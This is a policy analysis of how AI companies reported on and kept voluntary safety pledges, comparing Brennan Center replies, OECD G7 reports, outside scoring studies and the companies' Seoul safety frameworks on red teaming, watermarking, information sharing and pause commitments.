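The reviewers were sensibly stricter when the accord made a method part of the promise, as in "by sharing best practices", than when it only suggested what a company might do. But the top rating still required most of the examples, even optional ones. A platform that used one of the suggested ways of detecting deepfakes could keep its promise and still be rated as partly meeting it. A middling rating is therefore better evidence that a company reported too little than that it broke its promise.

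The method was good at catching vague answers. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts to manipulate the platform but described no particular mechanism, and the reviewers marked it down. They had no comparable way to catch false answers, so a company that invented a detailed programme would have scored better than one that described a real programme in a single vague sentence.

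The figures that firms gave did not always show how well their safeguards worked. TikTok told the Brennan Center that it had found over 97 percent of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity policies before anyone reported them. It presented this as a sign that its investment in detecting and labelling AI-generated content had worked. But the figure leaves out any deceptive videos that TikTok missed, and the policies cover more than AI-generated content. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had refused over 250,000 requests for images of leading American politicians in the month before the 2024 election, but it did not estimate how many such requests had succeeded.

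### Six answers about the White House pledge

The Brennan Center also asked signatories of the White House pledge about that pledge. It rated only the answers on the elections accord, but it published all the replies in a file that opens with an email from Amazon, Schrantz (2025), *Request for Amazon statement on AI voluntary commitments before January 16th*. The file contains replies from 12 companies, including Palantir, which had not signed the accord, but none from Anthropic or Meta. Microsoft received questions about both pledges but answered only about the accord. The other six White House signatories in the file described their work on the White House pledge as follows.

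| Company | Red teaming | Information sharing | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | In-house tests of Nova; methods developed with specialist companies | Membership of industry bodies; a government cybersecurity initiative | Invisible watermark on images and video; Content Credentials on images |
| Google | Tests for misuse, societal risks and national security; money for outside research | Signing the Seoul commitments; shared guidance and benchmarks | SynthID, now also for text and video |
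| Inflection | Internal tests; "exploring" the use of independent experts | A public safety benchmark; workshops | No formal watermarking system yet |
| OpenAI | More than 70 outside experts for GPT-4o | Frontier Model Forum; early access to o1 for US and UK institutes; summits | Content Credentials on images and video; audio watermark |
| Palantir | Testing tools and guidance for customers | Summits, working groups and briefings for Congress | Tools that track where data came from |
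| Stability AI | Internal programme since June 2024; outside vendors | Work with child-safety groups; a government cybersecurity group | Content Credentials on images and video made through its API |

Inflection came closest to admitting that it had not kept a promise. The red-teaming clause calls for external testing, but 18 months after signing, the company was still considering how to involve independent experts in evaluating its models. It also mentioned "independent audits" but did not describe any. Google, answering on the same clause, named no outside testers of its models either. It instead described a $10 million fund, set up with other companies and philanthropists, that helps independent researchers study how to test advanced models. That is different from having outsiders test Gemini, though a reader could easily mistake the fund for external red teaming.

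Amazon's reply has a similar gap. The company had worked with other companies to develop tests for weapons risks and deception, but it did not say whether those companies had tested Nova.

Inflection's answers look worse partly because it responded to a stricter text. It copied the White House's public summary of the pledge into its reply and addressed that, while Google, OpenAI and Palantir addressed the clause headings, which are weaker on testing and marking. Inflection's lack of a watermark also matters less than it seems, since its flagship model produced no images or audio. The Brennan Center could have avoided some of this confusion by sending every company the same text of the clauses with its request.

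The companies differed most on information sharing. Google cited its signature on the Seoul commitments as evidence that it was keeping the White House ones, though signing a second pledge does not itself share information about risks. OpenAI listed a day of demonstrations and receptions during the United Nations General Assembly. It also reported a much more relevant effort, a working group at the Frontier Model Forum that would let developers confidentially tell one another about dangerous capabilities. But it put this under the clause on reporting vulnerabilities, so someone who read only its answer on information sharing would have missed it.

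Palantir gave the clearest explanation based on its products. It wrote that it does not focus on developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most of the clauses concern, and that it had tried to act in the spirit of the pledge instead. For red teaming, it attached its own guide to testing software that uses language models. The guide recommends red teaming with people who know the subject but reports no results from any such exercise.

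In its answer on marking, Palantir used "provenance" in a different sense. Its software records where a customer's data came from, which helps an analyst check a report but would not tell a voter whether a photograph is fake. Better drafting could have prevented this answer, but Palantir would still have had little to mark.

### The G7 questionnaire

The G7 countries' 2023 code of conduct for AI developers covers many of the same subjects as the pledges. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, launched a questionnaire on how organisations apply the code. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asks organisations to describe how they test their systems, whether they use independent experts, how they share information about incidents, and whether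 they label or watermark AI-generated content.

Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025, according to the OECD's public list. Six of the 16 White House signatories took part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Meta, Apple and Nvidia were among the ten that did not. Reporting is voluntary, so they broke no promise by not filing. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that advised on the questionnaire's design filed a report.

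Anthropic and OpenAI each filed a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* on the same day in April 2025. The table compares some of their answers.

| Question, shortened | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How do you test your models? | Human and automated red teaming; over 100 outside testers for GPT-4o | See the company's Transparency Hub |
| Do you use independent experts? | Yes; see the previous answer, which names METR, Apollo Research and two government institutes | See the Transparency Hub |
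| Do you share information about incidents? | "When appropriate", with customers, partners, regulators or the public | See the Transparency Hub; has signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement |
| Do you mark AI-generated content? | Content Credentials on images and video | See the Transparency Hub |
| Do you use incident reports to identify risks? | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic kept its report to ten pages by referring readers to the Transparency Hub on its website, while OpenAI's ran to 30 pages and Microsoft's to 60, according to Bogen and colleagues. A shorter report doesn't mean that Anthropic did less, and it was more specific than OpenAI about incidents because it named an agreement. But about a third of all the reports relied heavily on links, which make it hard to track changes from year to year because a company can rewrite its website at any time.

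The two companies gave exactly the same answer only to the yes-or-no question in the table, and we learn very little from it. Both use incident reports, but one might read a few a year and the other thousands.

#### Why the answers are hard to compare

Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 of the reports and found that they differed in what they covered. Thirteen described the whole organisation, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on specific models. Some organisations wrote as developers and others as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems to use. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) also attributed the wide variation partly to the questionnaire's lack of structure.

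The wording of the questions made this worse, because many ask whether an organisation does something, which a company can answer by confirming that it has a policy. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave measurements such as error rates, and they often left it unclear whether a practice existed or was only planned. The Future of Life Institute got more comparable answers by asking about narrower facts. For example, OpenAI and Google could both state in a few words the longest continuous access that outside testers had to a model.

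Companies might not welcome more precise questions. Bogen and colleagues report that researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they interviewed 11 participants and proposed ranking or scoring the reports. A company with weak practices has an obvious reason to prefer open questions, but they put a company with strong practices at a disadvantage because readers cannot easily see that it does more than its competitors.

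The OECD does little to check the answers. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true. Anthropic's links were evidently enough to satisfy the requirement to answer every question. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for giving false information, but someone other than its staff would probably have to discover it.

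This limits what anyone can conclude from the reports. The OECD (2025) found that larger technology companies tend to have more advanced practices, especially in assessing risks to society as a whole. That may well be true, but the OECD relied on the companies' own descriptions, and large companies have more people to write them.

#### The 2026 round

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version with a simpler structure, which separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its work. This should reduce one cause of the earlier confusion, since Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea received the same questions in the first version. Companies in the same role should also be easier to compare, though the OECD still does not verify their answers.

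By the end of November 2026, the OECD's list showed 35 reports for the year. The White House signatories with reports on the list were Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and apparently Google. Meta and Apple were again missing.

In May, more than 50 organisations publicly promised to use the new version. Two of them, Amazon and Mistral AI, had no 2026 report on the list six months later. Anthropic had filed one, although it was not among the organisations that had made the promise. Amazon's only report dated from 31 October 2025, and the OECD's rules call for a new one at least every 12 months. The list therefore shows that Amazon's next report is overdue, though the company may still file one.

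## How outside scorers graded the signatories

Two outside groups have graded AI companies on safety, while the OECD publishes companies' answers without grading them. In 2025 Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House pledge, clause by clause. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published letter grades for nine AI companies, four of which had signed that pledge. Only Wang's team scored companies against the text of a pledge, so their scores are better evidence of how companies interpreted it.

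### How the researchers turned clauses into scores

The White House clauses contain no test for deciding whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight clauses into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the pledge. The red-teaming clause, for example, became three indicators: whether a company's own staff red-team its models, whether outside experts do, and whether the tests cover all the listed risks. With 16 companies, this made 480 scores.

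The researchers used only what the companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024. They collected system cards, blog posts, policies and technical reports, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. They left out leaks, news reports and other people's analyses.

Two of the four authors independently scored every company, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. All four then discussed the scores the two had disagreed on. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough to show that it met the indicator, and 0 if its documents contained too little evidence or the search found nothing relevant.

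The researchers' scoring criteria are often stricter than the pledge. The information-sharing clause asks companies only to "work toward" sharing information with governments, but to earn the point, a company needed a lasting arrangement for passing on non-public information. A company could therefore score 0 without breaking its promise.

The clause on rewards for outsiders who report flaws lets companies either set up a bounty, contest or prize for their AI systems or include those systems in an existing bounty programme. The researchers treated these options as two separate indicators, so a company that did only one scored 50 percent. Google received that score for extending its existing programme to generative AI, although this was enough under the clause. Adobe, Amazon, Inflection and Meta also did one of the two and scored the same. The average for the clause was 34 percent, even though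 half the companies had done at least one of the two.

### The results

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, and Apple came last with 4. The average was 16 points, or 53 percent. Some of these points are defaults, which the researchers gave when a company did not make the kind of product an indicator covered. The last column of the table excludes default points from both each company's score and its possible total.

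| Company | Points out of 30 | Default points | Score without defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 (83%) | 0 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 (80%) | 4 | 77% |
| Google | 23 (77%) | 0 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 (73%) | 0 | 73% |
| Amazon | 20 (67%) | 1 | 66% |
| Meta | 20 (67%) | 0 | 67% |
| IBM | 16 (53%) | 4 | 46% |
| Nvidia | 15 (50%) | 4 | 42% |
| Salesforce | 15 (50%) | 4 | 42% |
| Palantir | 14 (47%) | 7 | 30% |
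| Cohere | 13 (43%) | 4 | 35% |
| Scale AI | 12 (40%) | 4 | 31% |
| Adobe | 11 (37%) | 0 | 37% |
| Inflection | 11 (37%) | 4 | 27% |
| Stability AI | 11 (37%) | 0 | 37% |
| Apple | 4 (13%) | 0 | 13% |

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten. Part of this gap comes from membership itself, which earned each of them two points for information sharing. Without those two indicators, the averages are still 73 and 42 percent. The members are mostly large developers that publish long reports on their models, which probably explains more of the gap.

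The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher on average than the eight that signed in September, at 69 percent compared with 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fit the pledge better. Six of those seven belong to the Forum, so this is largely the same pattern. Inflection, the seventh, scored below the September group's average.

The totals also depend on how many indicators the researchers split each clause into. Public reporting has seven and red teaming has three, so a company gains more from a thorough model card than from thorough red teaming. If each clause counted equally, Nvidia's score would drop from 50 to 42 percent.

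### Patterns within the three clauses

| Clause and average | Indicator | Companies with the point | Of these, by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming, 35% | Internal red teaming | 7 | 0 |
| | External red teaming | 8 | 0 |
| | Tests cover all listed risks | 2 | 0 |
| Information sharing, 53% | Shares with other companies | 9 | 0 |
| | Shares with government | 2 | 0 |
| | Belongs to a forum | 16 | 0 |
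| | Forum shares information on risks | 7 | 0 |
| Marking, 92% | Marks audio | 14 | 9 |
| | Marks images and video | 15 | 8 |
| | Has a tool for checking | 15 | 8 |
| | Works with industry on a standard | 15 | 8 |

All 16 companies earned the forum point by joining the same government consortium, which raised the average for information sharing from 38 percent to 53 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic are the two companies in both rows that have only two.

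The researchers were not always consistent about what earned credit. Their criteria require a company to share non-public information with other companies, but they credited IBM and Salesforce just for belonging to the AI Alliance, a group of developers and researchers that promotes open and responsible AI. Inflection got no credit for belonging to the Partnership on AI. Stability AI got the point for a forum that shares information on risks because it had committed to sharing information about child sexual abuse material, but Meta got no credit for saying that it intended to set up a programme to detect insider threats.

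Low scores for red teaming often reflect a lack of detail in what companies reported. Nine companies got no point for internal red teaming, but six of them had reported some red teaming of their models. Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection and Salesforce had not shown that their tests covered the required risks, and Stability AI had not distinguished its own testers from outsiders. At the other three, Cohere, Palantir and Scale AI, the researchers found no internal red teaming of the company's own models.

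The scores for external red teaming can be odd. Cohere got the point for its contest entry, while IBM got no credit for tests it commissioned but did not describe, even though those tests may well have been more thorough.

### Why 92 percent is too high for marking

The 16 companies earned 59 of the 64 possible points for marking AI-generated content, but 33 of the 59 were awarded by default. The eight companies with nothing to mark got four each, and Amazon got one for audio. The eight companies whose models made audio or images averaged 84 percent, which is still the highest average of any clause.

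Default points affect individual companies' scores more. Anthropic's 24 of 30 points include four default points for marking. Removing them from both numbers leaves it with 20 of 26, or 77 percent, and its lead over Google almost disappears. Adobe and Inflection both have 11 points, but four of Inflection's are defaults. Without them, Inflection falls to 27 percent, while Adobe stays at 37 percent.

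The researchers did not apply the rule evenly. They gave Palantir half of its 14 points by default, including all three for protecting model weights, because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. The red-teaming clause covers new, more powerful models, so they could have excused Palantir from it for the same reason, but they gave it zero.

A fairer method would be to mark such indicators "not applicable" and leave them out of the total, as the Brennan Center did with the elections accord. This would lower the average across all 480 scores only slightly, from 53 percent to just under 50, but it would stop companies from gaining points for products they don't make.

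### Figures that disagree

Wang and colleagues give the average score as 53 percent in the abstract of the full paper, 54 percent in the abstract of the shorter conference paper, and 52 percent in the summary on the conference proceedings' website. The full paper also includes a grid of all 480 scores, which add up to 256 points, or 53.3 percent. The tables above follow the grid because it is the safest source.

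Both papers also give two averages for protecting model weights, 17 percent and 23 percent, because they score Palantir in two different ways. The grid gives it the full three points by default, which produces the higher average, while the text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero. Those three points also explain why Palantir's total is 47 percent in the grid but 37 percent in the text.

A smaller conflict concerns Scale AI, which has a point in the grid for sharing information with other companies, although the researchers wrote that it didn't earn the point because its partnerships were commercial. If the written reasons are right, Scale AI has 11 points instead of 12, and the average for information sharing is 52 percent.

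None of these differences changes the overall picture, but they make small gaps between companies unreliable.

### What the scorers' disagreements reveal

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, before discussing them. Disagreement is a rough sign of ambiguity, because two careful people applying a clear rule to the same documents should usually reach the same answer.

Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which seems generous. Two people who each answered yes at random about half the time would agree on about half the scores. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be about 0.5, or moderate on the usual scale, if each scorer answered yes about as often as yes appears in the final scores.

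*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which inspired the method, also had two people answer yes-or-no questions about AI companies from public information, but its researchers wrote their own indicators and could make them as precise as they liked. Its scorers agreed on 85.2 percent of 1,000 scores, with a kappa of 0.67. The agreement rate was almost the same in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and rose to 89.4 percent in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The later editions are less comparable because companies could submit reports on themselves.

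The gap of almost ten points between the 2023 index and the White House study suggests that the pledge's wording made scoring harder, but we can't tell from it how much harder. Wang and colleagues blame both the ambiguous wording and the varying detail in companies' documents. They also refined their criteria as they scored, so some early disagreements may have come from unfinished criteria. They report only an overall rate, so we can't check whether the scorers disagreed most about the vaguest clauses.

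Agreement between scorers also doesn't prove that a clause is clear, because two researchers from the same team may share an interpretation that a company would reject. For example, both could have agreed that Meta's public papers did not count as information sharing, although Meta claimed they did.

### The problem of scoring silence as zero

A company that does a great deal but publishes nothing about it gets a 0, the same as a company that does nothing. Stability AI, for example, got no point for internal red teaming, although the programme it described to the Brennan Center may have met the criteria.

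Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep promises without publishing evidence. They defend their approach on the grounds that the pledge was public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. Companies can also raise their scores by publishing more. These are good reasons to reward disclosure, but a lack of published evidence doesn't show that a company did nothing.

A zero reveals more on some clauses than on others. A bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that has published nothing about one probably doesn't have one. Companies have better reasons to keep quiet about how they protect model weights. IBM and Nvidia sell related security services but scored zero because they did not clearly say they use them for their own models. It would be surprising if they used none of them.

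Asking the companies can reduce this problem. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* sent companies their initial scores and let them object. During this process for the next edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies clarified what they had already published and disclosed new information, so some of their scores could rise without any change in their practices. Wang and colleagues describe no such exchange with the 16 signatories.

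The researchers' written reasons for their scores reveal more than the totals about how companies interpreted a clause, because they help separate companies that published nothing from those that may have read the clause differently. Fourteen companies got no point for sharing information with government. For 11 of them, the researchers noted some contact with officials or some published work but decided not to count it, so these zeros depend on what "information sharing" means. The researchers found nothing comparable for Amazon, Apple and IBM, so those zeros show only that the three companies had published no such evidence.

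### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is meant to judge how responsibly companies develop AI, rather than whether they kept a particular pledge. It uses 37 indicators in six areas and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected the evidence, and seven outside experts on AI and its governance graded the companies from A+ to F. The experts graded the areas they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged their grades.

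The table shows the overall grades and the three areas closest to the clauses on red teaming, marking and information sharing.

| Company | White House and Seoul pledges signed | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Both | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Both | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Both | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
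| Meta | Both | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Seoul | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Neither | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D |
| xAI | Seoul | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Neither | F (0.47) | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral AI | Seoul | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table. The C fits its grading scale better, because a C+ starts at 2.3.

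Alibaba Cloud signed neither pledge but scored about the same as Z.ai and higher than xAI and Mistral, all three of which signed in Seoul. A signature is therefore a poor guide to a company's grade, though with so few companies, this doesn't prove that signing makes no difference.

The four companies that appear in both studies rank in the same order, except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. This agreement only mildly supports either ranking, because both studies rely heavily on what companies publish.

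The grades don't measure how well a company kept a particular clause. Marking AI-generated content, for example, is one of nine indicators under Current Harms, alongside safety benchmarks, user privacy, serious incidents and military use. The institute praised Google's watermarking, but Google still got a C for Current Harms. Because the experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, outsiders can't work out a separate grade for marking.

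The index is better at identifying companies whose conduct contradicts their policies, because it also uses journalism and tests by outside researchers. Meta's whistleblower policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers lowered the grade because Meta had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. Wang and colleagues deliberately ignored such contradictions. They credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

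The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that when a company discloses little, it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It tried to fill the gaps with a survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. It also gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises where the government already tells them what it expects.

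Even with this help, the experts treated missing evidence differently. When they graded governance at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, some thought there was little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F. That grade fairly reflects how little they disclose, but it is much weaker evidence of how they treat their employees.

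## How the Seoul signatories' safety frameworks differ

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments each promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the AI summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025. This is much easier to check than a promise to "work toward" information sharing, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Most signatories published one, but their frameworks differ widely on how dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back, and on how firmly the company promises to do so.

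### What the framework had to contain

Under the UK government's text, a company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company must also describe how it will choose safeguards, what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and who is responsible.

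The Seoul commitments do not define "severe", and they let companies base thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, how people will use the model, or "other relevant risk factors". One company could therefore set its threshold by what a model can do, and another by how much danger the model adds beyond similar ones that competitors already sell. The second approach later gave companies a reason to weaken their promises to pause.

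### Who published a framework

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them. The number was still 12 when METR updated the comparison that December.

Six of the remaining eight, including Mistral AI and Z.ai, had no framework, according to METR's list from late 2025. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not published the framework for severe risks that the pledge called for. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. Samsung's approach is easier to justify, because the pledge covers only models that match the most advanced ones, and a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to do so.

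Lack of time doesn't explain the missing frameworks well. 01.AI and MiniMax signed three days before the summit, so they could hardly have met the deadline, but they still had no framework ten months later. Magic and Nvidia signed the same day as those two, and both are among the 12 companies with frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no safety framework in June 2026. Z.ai had also signed a set of Chinese safety commitments that include defining "realistic safety risk baselines", but had not published a framework under those either. For the other four companies, METR's list from late 2025 is the latest evidence.

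xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and planned to replace it within three months. The final version is dated 20 August, about three months later than planned. The Seoul text does not rule out drafts, so xAI could argue that it had delivered on time, and METR's March count must have included the draft.

The delay mattered because xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in July. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, notes that the draft contained specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published a month after the model, no longer included them. According to the Future of Life Institute, it did contain numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control.

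### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risks, and governing the whole process. A framework could score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider."

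Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8. The median was 18 percent. The Seoul pledge does not require most of the 65 practices, so a low score does not mean that a company broke it. The researchers also judged only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third, but SaferAI had helped write its framework, so that result deserves some caution.

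The study also found that a company that copied the best practice from the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54 percent. To calculate this, the researchers took the highest score any company earned on each criterion and combined them using their usual weights. Suppose there were only two criteria, equally important. If one company scored 80 and 10 percent and another scored 20 and 60, their totals would be 45 and 40 percent. A company that matched the higher score on each criterion would total 70 percent.

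Such a company could, for example, copy G42's committee of senior managers for AI risk and OpenAI's internal group that reviews test results and advises the leadership. Since 54 percent is three times the median, most companies could promise far more without inventing new practices. The gap is widest in governance, where the imaginary company would score 75 percent and the median is 20. Companies can borrow many governance practices from banks and airlines. The gap is narrowest in deciding how much risk is acceptable, at 39 percent against 17, perhaps because good methods do not exist yet.

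Companies may find it harder to keep all these promises than to copy them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered the leading developers. Such companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

The table sets SaferAI's scores beside METR's record of three elements that the Seoul text calls for.

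| Company | SaferAI score | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
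| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

Only six of the 20 signatories have frameworks that contain all three elements, and so clearly delivered what they had promised. An element marked "yes" may still be a weak promise. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

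Cohere's framework has none of the three. It deals mainly with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Cohere said it left out risks such as self-replication because studies of them were limited in their "methodological maturity". This is a reasonable objection to a particular threshold, but the Seoul text requires thresholds for severe risks of some kind. Cohere might have a better defence if its models do not match the most advanced ones, because the pledge would then not cover them.

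### Different ideas of severe risk

Companies that did set thresholds disagreed about how much harm counts as severe. xAI's framework covers a significant risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

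The firms also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. In the version of Meta's framework that METR compared, the most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out an attack. If a new model could guide a novice through making a known virus, but two competitors' models could already do the same, the new model would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, while Meta could argue that it did not cross Meta's.

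It is also hard to check whether a model has crossed most of the thresholds, although the Seoul text requires that this be possible. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the 12 companies scores of 10 percent or less for numerical thresholds. Many frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (significant extra help for an attacker) without specifying how much help counts. OpenAI was more precise about AI that improves AI. Its most serious threshold in this area is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

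Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. Version 2.0 of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. Version 3.0 compares progress only with "historical rates". The older example would have given outsiders something to measure.

### Outside testing, unknown risks and warnings to governments

Signatories must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their risks, and their frameworks differ widely on this. The table compares five companies' frameworks, using the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored.

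| Company | Outside testing and audits | Telling governments about dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Roughly annual outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" | Will notify a US government body if a model needs more than basic safeguards |
| G42 | Annual outside audits; expert advice on tests "as deemed appropriate" | Will give the UAE government more detailed information than the public |
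| Google DeepMind | Outside advice is optional | Aims to tell "appropriate government authorities" if a model poses a "material risk to overall public safety" |
| OpenAI | Outside tests of safeguards if OpenAI considers them necessary and good testers are available | Mentions working with governments but not what it would tell them |
| xAI | "May" give approved outside red teams fuller versions of its publications | "May notify" law enforcement |

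In Anthropic's annual outside review, a reviewer could confirm that the company wrote the required report on a model and sent it to the right executives, without judging whether the model was safe. G42's promised audits of whether it follows its framework may have a similar limit.

xAI's answers became weaker between February and August 2025. In the draft, it committed to letting outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. The final version replaced both commitments with things xAI "may" do.

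#### Who controls the findings

None of the 12 companies promised to let outside testers write up their findings independently and without suppression, so Stelling and colleagues gave them all zero on this criterion. This matches practice at OpenAI and Google, which both keep some control over what testers publish from pre-release testing. A tester who found an embarrassing but harmless flaw could not rely on any of these frameworks to get it published.

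Anthropic has since made a promise of this kind, but only to outside reviewers of its reports, not to people who test its models. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to publish regular Risk Reports on its models. Reviewers of these reports must protect confidential information, but Anthropic promises not to otherwise restrict what they publish, including criticism of how it treated them.

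Anthropic must commission such a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said its models did not yet require outside review, though it was running trials. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request a review and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

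#### Looking for risks that nobody has listed

In open-ended red teaming, testers search for kinds of danger that the company has not thought of. A team that tests only whether a model helps with weapons and cyberattacks might never notice that it talks people out of taking their medication. The Seoul pledge mentions red teaming for "novel threats".

The frameworks contain almost nothing on how to find unknown kinds of risk. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero for such processes, and none scored more than 10 percent. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia indicated that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described a process for finding them. OpenAI's first framework included a "dedicated workstream" for identifying new categories of risk, so the company evidently once thought it could promise such a process.

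Some companies may do this work without promising it. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red teaming in 2022 research, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether it still did this. Companies that do such work could write it into their frameworks without revealing anything sensitive about the results.

#### Warnings to governments

Anthropic and G42 scored 90 percent for sharing information with other companies and governments because they specified what they would share and with whom. OpenAI scored 10 percent, although it had already agreed to let a US government institute test its models, so its framework understates what it does. But that agreement lets the government look for dangers, whereas a promise to notify the government would oblige OpenAI to report any dangers the company found.

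Anthropic may no longer make the promise that earned its score. The governance commitments in version 3.0 of its policy do not include notifying the US government when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic does promise to share policy recommendations with policymakers on the most worrying biological and chemical threats, and it covers some legal duties in separate documents, so it may still tell the government about a dangerous model.

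### How companies revised their promises to pause

The most demanding part of the Seoul text is the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the company's thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, and that the final decision usually rests with executives. OpenAI's framework is firmer in places, committing the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the most serious threshold without adequate safeguards.

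#### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic used to describe its framework as a "public commitment" not to train or release models capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote contained an escape clause. In the framework's first version, from 2023, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the framework's thresholds without equivalent protections.

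Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it will keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now mostly a recommendation for the industry.

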